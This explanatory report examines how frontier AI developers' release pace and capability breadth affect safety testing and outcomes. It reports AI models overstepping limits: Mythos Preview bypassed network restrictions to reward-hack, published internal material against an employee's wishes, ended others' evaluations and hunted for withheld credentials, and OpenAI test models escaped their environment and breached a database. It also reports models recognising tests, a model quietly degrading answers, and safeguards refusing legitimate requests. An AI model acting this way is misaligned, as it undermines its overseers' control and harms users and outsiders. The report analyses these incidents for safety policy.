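# How AI developers' release pace and capability breadth affect safety

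## Release pace, capability breadth and safety outcomes explained

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build large AI models, which learn from enormous amounts of text and other data and can then answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. The most capable models at any given time are called frontier models. Their developers differ in release pace, meaning how often they release models and how long they wait between finishing a model's training and releasing it. They also differ in capability breadth, meaning the range of media, tools, subject areas, degrees of autonomy and user groups that their models cover.

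Release pace and capability breadth could both affect safety, but it isn't obvious in which direction. A company that waits longer to release a model has more time to test it, but also goes longer without learning from ordinary users, and its own staff may be using the model every day in the meantime. "Fast" can describe how quickly a company trains models, starts using them internally, or offers them to the public, and a company can speed up one of these while delaying another.

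### From training to general release

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview is a useful case to study because the company's *System Card* (2026) describes at length what went wrong with the model.

In pretraining, a model learns from a huge body of text, much of it from the internet. In post-training, the company turns the model into an assistant, partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a grader rewards the attempts that score well. A typical failure in reinforcement learning is reward hacking, which The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* defines as completing tasks in risky, unintended ways to earn a higher reward. Mythos Preview, for example, sometimes got around the network restrictions in its training environment, reached the internet and downloaded data that let it skip the work. It tried this in about 0.05% of training episodes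 and succeeded in about 0.01%. Anthropic reviewed several hundred thousand transcripts, so even 0.01% means dozens of cases.

The next stage is internal use, when the company's own staff work with the model before, or instead of, any public release. The model may have very wide access during this stage. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, OpenAI employees can give a model access to the wider internet, the messaging service Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure. Anthropic used to open a new model to staff as soon as its test results during training looked good enough. With Mythos Preview, it first held the model back for 24 hours while a team ran about a dozen checks. For example, the team replayed a week of real requests from Anthropic's own coding work, and security specialists pressed the model to steal its own weights (the numerical parameters that let whoever has them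 run the model). The team found no evidence of coherent hidden goals, and staff began using the model on 24 February 2026.

A few dozen significant incidents followed. An early version published internal technical material on a public web page, against the wishes of the employee it was working for. When a researcher asked the model to end one evaluation, it also ended everyone else's similar evaluations, despite specific warnings to be careful. Early versions also searched computer memory for credentials and found some that Anthropic had deliberately kept from them. The 24-hour check had caught none of the most concerning behaviour. Anthropic attributes this partly to the rarity of such behaviour and partly to the difficulty of imitating very long working sessions in a test. It adjusted the training in response, and all of the severe incidents involved versions older than the final one, but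 the company had used those older versions without knowing how risky they were.

To test the safety of Mythos Preview, Anthropic ran 2,300 sessions in which a second AI model probed it in simulated situations. Anthropic also gave outside groups, including government organisations, access to test for dangers such as help with cyberattacks or weapons. Tests are unreliable when they don't resemble real use or when the model can tell that it is being tested. In about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioural tests, Anthropic found signs in the model's internal activity that the model was treating the situation as a possible test. A short release schedule makes it harder to run these tests, involve outside groups and check whether the results are reliable.

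On 7 April Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to a limited set of partners that maintain important software, for defensive cybersecurity only. The model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers by itself, and attackers could use that skill as easily as defenders. Restricting access reduces the number of people who might misuse a model but doesn't prevent the model's own mistakes, so Anthropic urged its partners not to use it where a reckless action could do harm that is hard to reverse. In a staged release, developers start with selected users like these and widen access in steps.

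Anthropic released a related model, Fable 5, to the public on 9 June. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (Anthropic, 2026) describes it as a model of the same class with added safeguards, which hand queries on risky topics to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Safeguards on a public model have to hold against strangers who are trying to defeat them. Three days after the launch, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off access for all foreign nationals. The government was worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting past the safeguards (aicentral, *Grounded*). Anthropic couldn't reliably separate foreign nationals from other users, so it shut the model off for all customers, as Moon (2026) reported the next day in *Anthropic blocks all customers' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The model was back on 1 July, according to Schenck (2026)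 in *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back, and that's no fairy tale*.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life in much the same way, into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next.

### The two quantities in release pace

A company can release models often and still wait a long time before releasing a particular one. Anthropic's public flagship moved quickly from Claude Opus 4.6 to Claude Opus 4.8 between early April and early June 2026, but over the same months the company held back a stronger model. The public got Fable 5 fifteen weeks after Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview. Throughout those weeks there was a release gap, a difference in capability between the best model inside the company and the best one the public could use.

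OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is close to the reverse case. It came just over a year after GPT-5, the previous flagship, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra*. But OpenAI determined only on 7 August 2026 that Astra might have "Critical" cybersecurity capability, the top level in its own safety rules, and the first outside customers got the model on 3 September, less than four weeks later. Some Astra training was still running in mid-August, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), so the wait between the end of training and release was probably a matter of weeks. The interval between releases is much shorter if one counts models like GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released between the two flagships.

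GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, and OpenAI said it then spent six months making the model safer before launching it in March 2023. More than 50 outside experts, in fields from chemistry to law, took part in the testing, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*. OpenAI wrote that it took so long partly because it feared a race between developers would lower safety standards. It found the launched version much safer in most cases than an early version, which is decent evidence that the safety work had an effect, but not that six months was enough. The Alignment Research Center, which had checked whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources, called the testing so far "insufficient for many reasons", according to *How Do OpenAI’s Efforts To Make GPT-4 “Safer” Stack Up*, a commentary from the Federation of American Scientists.

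A developer can also delay a full release by publishing smaller versions first, as OpenAI did in 2019 with GPT-2, a text generator far weaker than current models. The company released four sizes over nine months, from 124 million parameters in February to 1.5 billion in November. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), it explained that the gaps gave it time to analyse risks and benefits as the models grew. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a survey from Stanford, gives a fuller list of motives: OpenAI wanted time to test for bias and prepare for misuse, and to give society time to adapt.

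OpenAI and its partners used the nine months for research. In a Cornell University survey, people gave text from the largest GPT-2 model a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the second-largest and 6.07 for the third-largest. The small gain from the second-largest model to the largest made OpenAI more willing to release the full model. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the largest model's text, which the company thought was too low to rely on alone. OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", but it is hard to say how much the staged release helped, since GPT-2 may simply not have been much use to people with bad intentions. Other groups had also released larger language models before the nine months ended.

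In the final step, OpenAI published the weights of the largest version. Open weights let anyone run and modify a model on their own machines, and the developer can't take them back. Anthropic could switch Fable 5 off because customers only reached it through hosted services. A company can lose that option by accident. When Stability AI tried a staged release of its image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022, the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted version appeared. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) uses this case to argue for better protection against leaks.

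### Five dimensions of capability breadth

Media are the kinds of material a model takes in and produces, such as text, images or sound. Tools are the things it can operate, such as a web browser or a customer database. Subject areas are the fields it is competent in, and autonomy is how much it does without a person approving each step. The last dimension, user groups, is who gets access, from a handful of security teams to the general public.

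A model can be broad in some of these and narrow in others. Mythos Preview produces only text and had few users, but it was strong in many subjects and could do long stretches of engineering work with little human input. GPT-6 Astra has far more users. Infobae's *Fecha de lanzamiento de GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists its uses, which include filling in online forms, updating customer records, analysing scientific data, installing and testing software, and building and hosting a website or game from one instruction. OpenAI offered it to developers and, in stages, to subscribers, though The Straits Times noted that users on the free tier and the cheapest paid plan would not get it. For large business customers, it was off until an administrator turned it on.

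Companies also add breadth without a new model, by building products around an existing one. Two product notices that run alongside MacRumors' *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5, Its First Public Mythos-Class Model* (2026) give examples. In October 2026 Anthropic introduced Claude Duet, an agent that connects to a person's apps and suggests tasks before the person asks. In November it let users link their bank and card accounts to Claude, but limited Claude's autonomy by making the access read-only, so Claude can analyse spending but cannot move money.

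Each added capability is one more thing to test, and a developer's tests may not cover everything the model can do. For example, OpenAI excluded GPT-4's image abilities and customers' fine-tuning of the model from the scope of its system card.

### Rules, reports and outside checks

A safety framework is a developer's published set of rules for what safeguards each dangerous capability requires. As the UK government described the idea in 2023, a company sets risk thresholds in advance, commits to specific protections at each one, and prepares to pause if those protections aren't in place. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* calls for safeguards before release for a "High" capability, and during development too for a "Critical" one. An internal group recommends the safeguards, but OpenAI's leadership can reject its recommendations.

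A system card is a developer's report on a model's tests, risks and safeguards, and it can include information that directly affects customers. Anthropic disclosed on page 13 of the 319-page card for Fable 5 that the model would give weaker answers, without telling users, to requests that looked like work on developing frontier models. Aicentral wrote that developers objected within hours, and that Anthropic apologised and promised to make such restrictions visible.

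Outside evaluators are organisations that test a developer's models and safeguards with some independence. In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to give four of them (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire) access to internal models, training data and monitoring systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The access comes with conditions, which thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. For example, Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

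### Safety outcomes and the evidence for them

People can't observe safety directly, but they can observe safety outcomes, such as harm in use, an unauthorised action, a test result, or a company keeping or breaking a commitment. Different outcomes can support different conclusions about how safe a model is. Anthropic called Mythos Preview its best-aligned model to date, meaning the one that most reliably acts as its developers intend, but judged in the same passage that it probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any model the company had released. Anthropic compared the model to a seasoned mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but takes clients up harder climbs. A more capable model may make fewer mistakes but do more damage with each one, and people tend to supervise it less.

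The evidence on safety outcomes comes from incidents, from evaluations and from inside the companies. An incident proves that a failure can happen under real conditions. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models under test had escaped their isolated environment and broken into a database at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI tools. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* stressed that the public had no access to the versions involved, so the case shows that a model can harm outsiders before release. Incidents are much weaker evidence of how common a failure is, because a company that monitors closely and reports candidly will record more of them.

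Evaluations allow comparison between models by giving them the same tasks, but they can miss a lot. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the EU, treats a one-time test of a model's abilities as a lower bound on what may emerge in real use. Good behaviour in a test is even weaker evidence if the model can recognise that it is being tested.

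Organisational evidence shows how companies make decisions. It includes internal rules, testing schedules, staff accounts and court filings. It can show why a company released a model when it did, which test scores cannot, but much of it comes from people with something at stake. When California sued OpenAI in November 2026, the state's attorney general cited 80 incidents and blamed a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". This is a plaintiff's accusation. Supporting it would require evidence linking the company's speed to particular failures, because fast and slow developers also differ in their products, their users and how much they disclose.

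## How developers differ in pace and breadth

OpenAI and Anthropic released flagship models at the same pace over the past year, about one every ten weeks each. A flagship here is a new version of the most capable general-purpose line that a developer offers to the public. This excludes small, cheap and specialised models, as well as models like Claude Mythos that only vetted organisations can use.

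Most of the dates in the table come from Epoch AI, a research group that scores models from many developers on a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its data end on 13 August 2026 and cover only models it has scored. Later dates for OpenAI and Anthropic come from announcements and news reports, but the table does not cover the autumn for other developers. The information on weights comes mainly from a separate Epoch AI list that ends in December 2025.

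| Developer | Flagships since December 2025 | Median interval | Media and products | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.2 (11 Dec), GPT-5.4 (5 Mar), GPT-5.5 (23 Apr), GPT-5.6 Sol (9 Jul), GPT-6 Astra (3 Sep), GPT-6.2 Astra (mid-Nov) | 10 weeks | Text, images, video, speech; coding and computer-use agents; security models | Closed, except two gpt-oss models from 2025 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 (5 Feb), Opus 4.7 (16 Apr), Opus 4.8 (28 May), Fable 5 (9 Jun), Fable 5.1 (1 Sep), Fable 5.2 (9 Nov) | 10 weeks | Text and images in, text out; coding, office, browser and design products | Closed |
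| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.1 Pro (19 Feb) | 13 weeks, measured from Gemini 3 Pro (18 Nov 2025) | Text, images, video and sound in one model | Gemini closed, smaller Gemma models open |
| Meta | Muse Spark (8 Apr), Muse Spark 1.1 (9 Jul), Muse Spark 1.2 (5 Aug) | 8.5 weeks | General-purpose models | Llama 4 open, with limits on use |
| xAI | Grok 4.20 (17 Feb), Grok 4.3 Beta (17 Apr), Grok 4.5 (8 Jul), Grok 4.6 (12 Aug) | 8 weeks | General-purpose models, some smaller or faster | Grok 2 open, Grok 3 and 4 closed |
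| Mistral | Mistral Medium 3.5 (28 Apr) | One release only | General-purpose and reasoning models | Mixed |
| DeepSeek | V3.2 (1 Dec), V4-Pro (24 Apr), V4 Pro 0813 (13 Aug) | 18 weeks | General-purpose, reasoning and coding models | Mostly open |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.6 Max Preview (20 Apr), Qwen 3.7 Max (19 May), Qwen 3.8 Max (2 Aug) | 7 weeks | General-purpose models in many sizes; coding models | Qwen3-Max closed, many smaller models open |
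| Moonshot | Kimi K2.5 (27 Jan), Kimi K2.6 (20 Apr), Kimi K3 (16 Jul) | 12 weeks | General-purpose models; a coding model | Kimi K2 open, with limits on use |

Several of these medians are based on only two intervals. Meta's median of 8.5 weeks is the midpoint between gaps of 13 and four weeks, so it is a poor guide to Meta's normal pace. The eight-week median for Zhipu AI, another Chinese developer, is slightly more reliable because it is based on four versions of the company's GLM model released between December and June.

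A model with a higher version number isn't always better. Grok 4.3 Beta scored 149.2 on Epoch AI's index, while Grok 4.20, released two months earlier, scored 152.1.

Google's place depends on whether Gemini Flash, its cheaper line, is counted. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 157.1 in August, compared with 154.6 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the newest Pro model in the data. With the main Flash models included, Google made five releases between December and August, and its median interval falls from 13 weeks to nine. A similar question applies to Anthropic, which kept upgrading Claude Opus after Fable 5 came out. It released Opus 5 in July and Opus 5.5 in September, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) rates Opus 5.5 level with Fable 5.1 on most work. Counting both Opus models reduces Anthropic's median interval to six weeks.

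### How the counting rule changes the ranking

OpenAI's release count depends heavily on whether variants are included. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), a dated record of changes for software developers, lists three flagship models between 14 January and 7 August: GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Including every variant raises the count to 23. Ten of these are general-purpose text models, including the flagships, small versions such as GPT-5.4 nano, and "Pro" versions that use more computing power on hard problems. Nine handle speech or other sound, two are for coding, one makes images and one is for security testing. OpenAI also made six updates to the ChatGPT model it offers developers, which would bring the total to 29.

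Anthropic released four flagships in the same months, one more than OpenAI. But OpenAI released more than twice as many models overall. Anthropic released nine, counting those in its *Release notes* (2026) and the restricted Mythos Preview. Nine is arguably too many, since Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different restrictions, according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI.

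The order of other developers also depends on which releases are counted. LMMarketCap's *AI Model Release Tracker*, which counts variants, listed 32 releases from OpenAI, 18 from Google, 16 from Anthropic, 11 from Alibaba, nine from Meta, eight from Zhipu and seven from DeepSeek over 180 days ending around early November. Google looks slightly faster than Anthropic by this count, but slower if one compares only Google's Pro models with Anthropic's Opus and Fable models.

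A model's release date can be ambiguous. Epoch AI dates GPT-5.3 Codex, a coding model, to 5 February, but OpenAI's changelog lists its release to outside developers through the API on 24 February. A staged release also has more than one possible date. Business customers in Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for approved security work, got GPT-6 Astra days before ordinary subscribers were due to, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI unveils GPT-6 Astra with major advances in AI capabilities*.

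One way to measure release pace without relying on version numbers is to count only models that are clearly better than the last one. Ethan Mollick, a Wharton School professor who writes about AI, did this in a May 2026 timeline. Blockchain.News' *Anthropic and OpenAI Accelerate Breakthrough Model Gains* (2026) reports that the timeline included a model only if it beat its predecessor by at least three points on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. A similar rule applied to Epoch AI's index would exclude Claude Opus 4.7, which scored less than one point above Opus 4.6, well within the margin of error. It would keep Fable 5, which scored almost five points above Opus 4.8.

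Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, also measured improvements. They were building a simulation of the AI market and needed a realistic delay between updates to test scores. For each developer and each benchmark (a standard test), they used Epoch AI's archive to find the dates t₁, t₂, … tₙ on which the developer beat its own previous best score. They then took the average gap between one such date and the next:

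K = mean of (tᵢ₊₁ − tᵢ), in months

The median gap between a developer's new best scores was 2.57 months for OpenAI, 2.88 for Anthropic, 3.03 for xAI, 3.58 for Google and 4.75 for Meta. These gaps are not release intervals, because they leave out releases that set no new best score for the developer. They also depend on which models were tested on which benchmarks, and Meta's models had usable results on only nine of the 20. If means are used instead of medians, xAI has the shortest gap at 2.94 months, and OpenAI drops from first to fourth at 4.39 because a few of its gaps were very long.

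### Mollick's claim that only two companies were speeding up

Mollick (2026) argued on X on 19 June that if AI can speed up its own development even slightly, companies that benefit from this can be expected to make increasingly frequent releases of models, products and harnesses (the software around a model that lets it use tools and carry out tasks). Mollick thought this was happening at Anthropic and OpenAI but nowhere else.

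The next day, SwiftAlerts' *Plotting AI model release cadence* (2026) checked Mollick's pattern by counting major releases since the start of 2023. It found 13 from Anthropic, 11 from OpenAI, eight from Google, seven from Meta and five from DeepSeek. It also counted each developer's releases over a moving window of four quarters to see whether the pace was rising. By mid-2026 Anthropic's rate had roughly tripled to six a year, and OpenAI's had more than doubled to five. Google was at four after a burst of releases that spring, DeepSeek was at two and Meta was at zero. SwiftAlerts concluded that the dates fitted the pattern but couldn't establish the cause. More money, better management or a decision to release more often would produce the same curve.

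The check has some problems. SwiftAlerts excluded "point releases", yet its examples of releases that count include GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. It gave Meta a zero because it said Meta had released no frontier model since Llama 4 in April 2025. But Meta released Muse Spark in April 2026, and Epoch AI scored it only about two points below Gemini 3.1 Pro. SwiftAlerts also left out xAI, Alibaba and Moonshot, so the check can't support a claim about every other developer.

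The releases since June are a better test, because Mollick couldn't have picked the pattern to fit them. Before Mollick's post, the gaps between Anthropic's flagships had shrunk from 16 weeks in autumn 2025 to less than 2 weeks between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. The next two gaps were 12 and 10 weeks. OpenAI's gaps, starting from GPT-5.1 in November 2025, showed no trend, at 4, 12, 7, 11, 8 and about 10 weeks. Some of the supposedly slower companies sped up. Google's last two gaps between Flash models were 9 weeks and then 3. xAI's gap fell from 12 weeks to 5, and Meta's from 13 to 4.

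I would not put much weight on any single gap, but together they make the second half of Mollick's claim look wrong by August.

The first half of Mollick's claim holds up when comparing 2026 with 2023 or 2024, and more so for Anthropic if the newer Opus models count as flagships. By 3 September, Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) described OpenAI as having fallen behind its rivals' pace. Mollick's claim also covered products and harnesses, which SwiftAlerts didn't count.

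There is better evidence that AI speeds up work inside the companies. Anthropic said in June that Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase, and that its engineers were producing about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025 (Fortune, 2026). The time between Anthropic's flagship releases has shrunk far less than eightfold, so writing code is probably not the main limit on how often it releases them.

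Frequent releases don't necessarily mean faster progress, either. The best score on Epoch AI's index rose at a steady 14 points a year from September 2024 to June 2026. If a developer on that trend doubled its number of releases, each release would improve its score by less.

### Chinese releases and open weights

Ten Chinese companies launched 16 models in September 2026, according to a count by the newspaper Nikkei that NDTV reported. NDTV's own count for five large American developers was "at least 10-12". The Chinese total was higher, but the average was 1.6 models per Chinese company and at least two per American one. The counts aren't directly comparable, because NDTV included updates, variants and specialised versions. A single month is also a short period to compare, since LMMarketCap's worldwide count fell by 30% from one 30-day period to the next.

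The difference in openness is clearer, though it doesn't follow national lines exactly. DeepSeek and Moonshot published the weights of most of their leading models in Epoch AI's list. Alibaba published many Qwen models but not Qwen3-Max, its top model in 2025. Mistral, which is French, has released both open and closed models, and OpenAI and Google publish some weaker models but keep their flagships closed. Meta is known for its open Llama models, but the name of one of its newer models, Muse Spark Open, suggests that the rest of the Muse Spark line is closed.

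Developers can't recall open weights, so frequent open releases leave more old models in circulation. A company with closed models can retire the old one when it launches the next.

### Media, tools and users

Google and OpenAI both cover many media, but Google puts more of them into one model. In spring 2026 Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted text, images, video and sound, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted only text and images, according to partnerawesome's *AI Model Tracker*. OpenAI relies more on separate models, with GPT-Realtime-2 for spoken conversation, GPT Image 2 for pictures, and Sora 2 for making video clips up to 20 seconds long.

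Anthropic's models produce only text, but its wide range of products lets them use many tools and work autonomously. Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, began in January 2026 as a preview on Mac computers for subscribers to one expensive plan. By July it could run on Anthropic's servers and keep working after the user closed their laptop. In March Anthropic let some subscribers give Claude control of their computers to open files, point and click. It later added a design tool, a way to delegate tasks to Claude in Slack, and the ability for Claude to send email and manage calendars through Microsoft 365.

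The models have also become more autonomous. Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026) describes an experiment in which an Anthropic engineer asked Fable 5.2 to build a prototype operating system from an empty folder. Over eight days, the model coordinated more than 1,000 subagents that wrote, tested and reviewed code, and the resulting system starts up on a laptop. OpenAI built computer use into GPT-5.4 in March, and in July it added a trial feature for coordinating several agents with GPT-5.6.

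Both companies also vary what they offer by user group. Anthropic kept the split between Mythos and Fable in version 5.2. OpenAI's Daybreak programme has two tiers: Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders general models such as GPT-5.6 Sol, and Daybreak Red gives separately approved users a specialised model, GPT-5.6 Cyber, for work such as authorised penetration testing.

### What the companies say drives their choices

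Competition affected OpenAI's release of GPT-5.2, which came out on 11 December 2025, four weeks after GPT-5.1 and about three weeks after Google's Gemini 3 Pro. According to Storyboard18's *OpenAI fast-tracks GPT-5.2 launch after internal ‘code red’*, insiders described an urgent push to respond to Google. Chief executive Sam Altman paused less central projects to free up staff, so OpenAI gave up some breadth for speed, at least for a few weeks. Altman later said that Gemini 3 had hurt OpenAI's internal measures less than feared.

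Customers' complaints also shape releases, and frequent releases change a model's safeguards as often as its abilities. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) suggested that Fable 5.1 might set a pattern in which a release has to fix what customers dislike as well as offer a smarter model. Customers had objected to Fable 5's cost, data storage and refusals of legitimate requests. Anthropic said the new version's safeguards would step in 85% less often on medical and biology questions, and roughly 60% less often per session on cybersecurity for some users. Two months later it said Fable 5.2 had cut blocks by about another 55%. A drop like this could mean that the safeguards make fewer mistakes, catch less misuse, or both.

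Computing power is a large cost for developers and their customers, and many releases are partly attempts to get more out of it. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* promotes a model that beats GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 points on a test of professional work at less than a third of the cost. Anthropic said Opus 5.5 cost 40% less to run than Opus 5 on typical work. Cost also helps explain why developers sell several versions of a model. OpenAI sells GPT-5.6 as Sol for the hardest work, Terra as a compromise, and Luna for large volumes of simpler requests.

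Both companies are also preparing to sell shares to the public. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* described them as trying to convince investors that growth will justify enormous spending while assuring governments that their models are safe. In early September Anthropic's message was more commercial and OpenAI's more cautious, but Axios expected both to keep switching between these messages. A planned listing gives a company an incentive to show steady releases and rising revenue, though neither has said it set a release date for this reason.

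Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also said that development should be slow enough for safety practices to stay ahead of it, and presented this as a way to manage risk while still competing with China and delivering benefits in medicine, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026). Opus 5.5, Anthropic's first release after the company called for pacing, came three weeks after Fable 5.1, and Fable 5.2 followed seven weeks later. These release dates alone show no slowdown, but pacing concerns the growth of capability, so a company could slow down and still release often.

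## How a fast schedule cuts into testing

A launch date limits the time after training for internal and outside testing, fixing the problems testers find, and writing up the results. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute described a repeating cycle of testing and fixes before the company decides whether to release. If training finishes late and the launch date stays the same, the company has to run fewer rounds or spend less time on each.

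### Time to probe the model

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it allowed for safety testing from months to days (Semafor, *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate*, 2025). The story drew on eight people, some of them OpenAI staff and some outside testers (TechBriefly, *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns*, 2025). They said that testers had six months with GPT-4 and discovered some concerning capabilities only after two months. They also said that testers had less than a week with o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI was about to launch.

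Critics also complained about which tests OpenAI ran. OpenAI had committed to testing customised versions of its models. In these tests, staff fine-tune a model by training it further on specialised material, then check how much it could help someone who wanted to, for example, engineer a more transmissible virus. This requires custom datasets and outside experts. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reported that OpenAI's safety report for o3-mini gave a fine-tuning result only for GPT-4o, an older model. According to Outsource Accelerator's *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time*, former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler said the public deserved to know if the company wasn't following through.

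OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient and that it still tested thoroughly for catastrophic risks. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had "a good balance of how fast we move and how thorough we are". In the system card for o3, OpenAI reported that the model didn't reach the "High" threshold for biological and chemical, cybersecurity or self-improvement capability. That finding may well be correct, but a reassuring result after a few days of testing is fairly weak evidence if GPT-4's testers needed two months to find some of its capabilities.

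The account's main sources are anonymous, and GPT-4 may be an unfair comparison. Testers in 2022 had fewer ready-made tests and less experience with such models, so six months of testing then might have covered less than six months would in 2025.

By July 2026, testers had similar complaints about American frontier developers in general. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that some testers said they were getting far less time before release, in some cases days instead of weeks. The article didn't give the number of testers who said this or name the companies they meant, so it is hard to tell whether the problem had spread or more people were talking about it.

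### How many runs it takes to see a rare failure

Short testing is a particular problem for rare failures. Suppose a model does something harmful once in every 10,000 runs on average, and each test run is an independent sample of the work that users will give it. The chance of seeing at least one failure in n runs is

P = 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ

Testers would have a 95% chance of catching the failure with 30,000 runs, but only a 39% chance with 5,000. With 2,300 runs, the number of simulated sessions Anthropic used for Mythos Preview, the chance would be about 21%. Anthropic's real odds were probably better, because a second AI model was probing for problems during those sessions.

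If 5,000 test runs produce no failures, the testers can be 95% confident only that the true failure rate is below about 3 in 5,000, so a product that handles a million runs a day could still fail up to about 600 times a day.

How long this takes depends on how many runs a tester can do at once. If each run lasts an hour and the tester can do 30 at a time, about 5,000 runs would take a week and 30,000 would take six weeks. At 300 at a time, 30,000 runs would take just over four days.

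The formula is too optimistic in some ways. Test runs often resemble one another, and someone has to notice a failure. Extra runs also don't help much if the model detects that it is being tested.

Skilled testers choose prompts that follow up odd behaviour, and might find a problem in an afternoon that thousands of random prompts would miss. But they need time to get to know a model well enough to do this, and more computing power can't fully replace that time.

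### What outside testers can reach

Outside testers often have to share a single connection to the model, which limits how many requests they can send. Axios reported that they quickly hit this limit and can't run large evaluations before launch. In the example above, the limit would mean 30 runs at a time instead of 300. A company could therefore make a one-week testing window much more useful by raising the limit, without moving the launch date.

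Companies mostly decide how much access to give evaluators. Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at METR, told Axios that testing windows are short and access is limited because companies give access voluntarily and "you have to stay on their good side". METR takes no payment for its evaluations, but companies give it access to models and free usage, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. An evaluator in this position has some reason not to complain too strongly. In September 2026 six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a document promising to work with an independent auditor or evaluator, but that promise is also voluntary.

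Information from the developer can make up for some of the lost time. When METR evaluated GPT-5 before its release in 2025, it asked OpenAI to answer an "assurance checklist". METR's *Progress Report* (2025) says the answers increased its confidence that its measurements weren't misleading. Such answers help only if they are accurate, but they can settle questions that an outsider could spend weeks on.

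Outsiders have had longer access in some recent projects that aren't tied to a launch. METR analysed about 11 weeks of Anthropic's internal data, from mid-August to late October 2026, to estimate how fast the company's research was speeding up. Apollo Research is placing a team of six inside OpenAI for four months, according to thezvi. The team will study, among other things, whether training encouraged models to work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice if they did. Anthropic's redactions kept METR from publishing its more detailed estimates, and OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, though not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

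These projects address broader questions than whether a particular model is ready for release next week, but they show that developers can accommodate outsiders for months when they choose to.

### Time to fix what testers find

Finding a fault on the last day of testing does little good unless the company is willing to delay the release. Fixing it may mean retraining the model, and the new version then needs its own tests. To be 95% confident that a fix has pushed a failure below its old rate of one in 10,000, testers need another 30,000 runs without seeing it. The fix could also have caused a new problem elsewhere.

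Companies can start testing earlier by using checkpoints, which are versions of the model saved before training ends. This leaves more time for fixes, but the tested model differs from the one customers get. A former member of OpenAI's technical staff called it "bad practice to release a model which is different from the one you evaluated", in the Financial Times story quoted by Outsource Accelerator. OpenAI said its checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. If so, the practice seems reasonable, but someone still has to check the final version for differences.

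xAI fixed two faults in Grok 4 after its release in July 2025. When users asked the model for its surname, it searched the internet and picked up a viral meme in which Grok had called itself "MechaHitler". When they asked what it thought about a topic, it sometimes searched for what Elon Musk, who runs xAI, had said. According to Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, the company responded by changing the model's prompts, the standing instructions that it receives with every conversation, and published the details.

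A change like this is much quicker than retraining, which makes it tempting to release first and patch later. Testers wouldn't have needed 30,000 runs to find the second fault, since people commonly ask chatbots for their opinions. The first was harder to anticipate because it depended on a recent meme. Nolan's account doesn't establish how long xAI tested Grok 4, so we can't confidently blame the faults on a short schedule.

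### Late and missing system cards

Writing up test results is the easiest job to postpone, because a company can launch a model without a report. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 and advertised it as its most capable model. On 2 April, a spokesperson told Fortune that Google had tested the model before release and that documentation was "forthcoming" (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*). TIME reported that the first model card (another name for a system card) appeared 22 days after the release and had only a brief section on safety tests. Google published a fuller version on 28 April.

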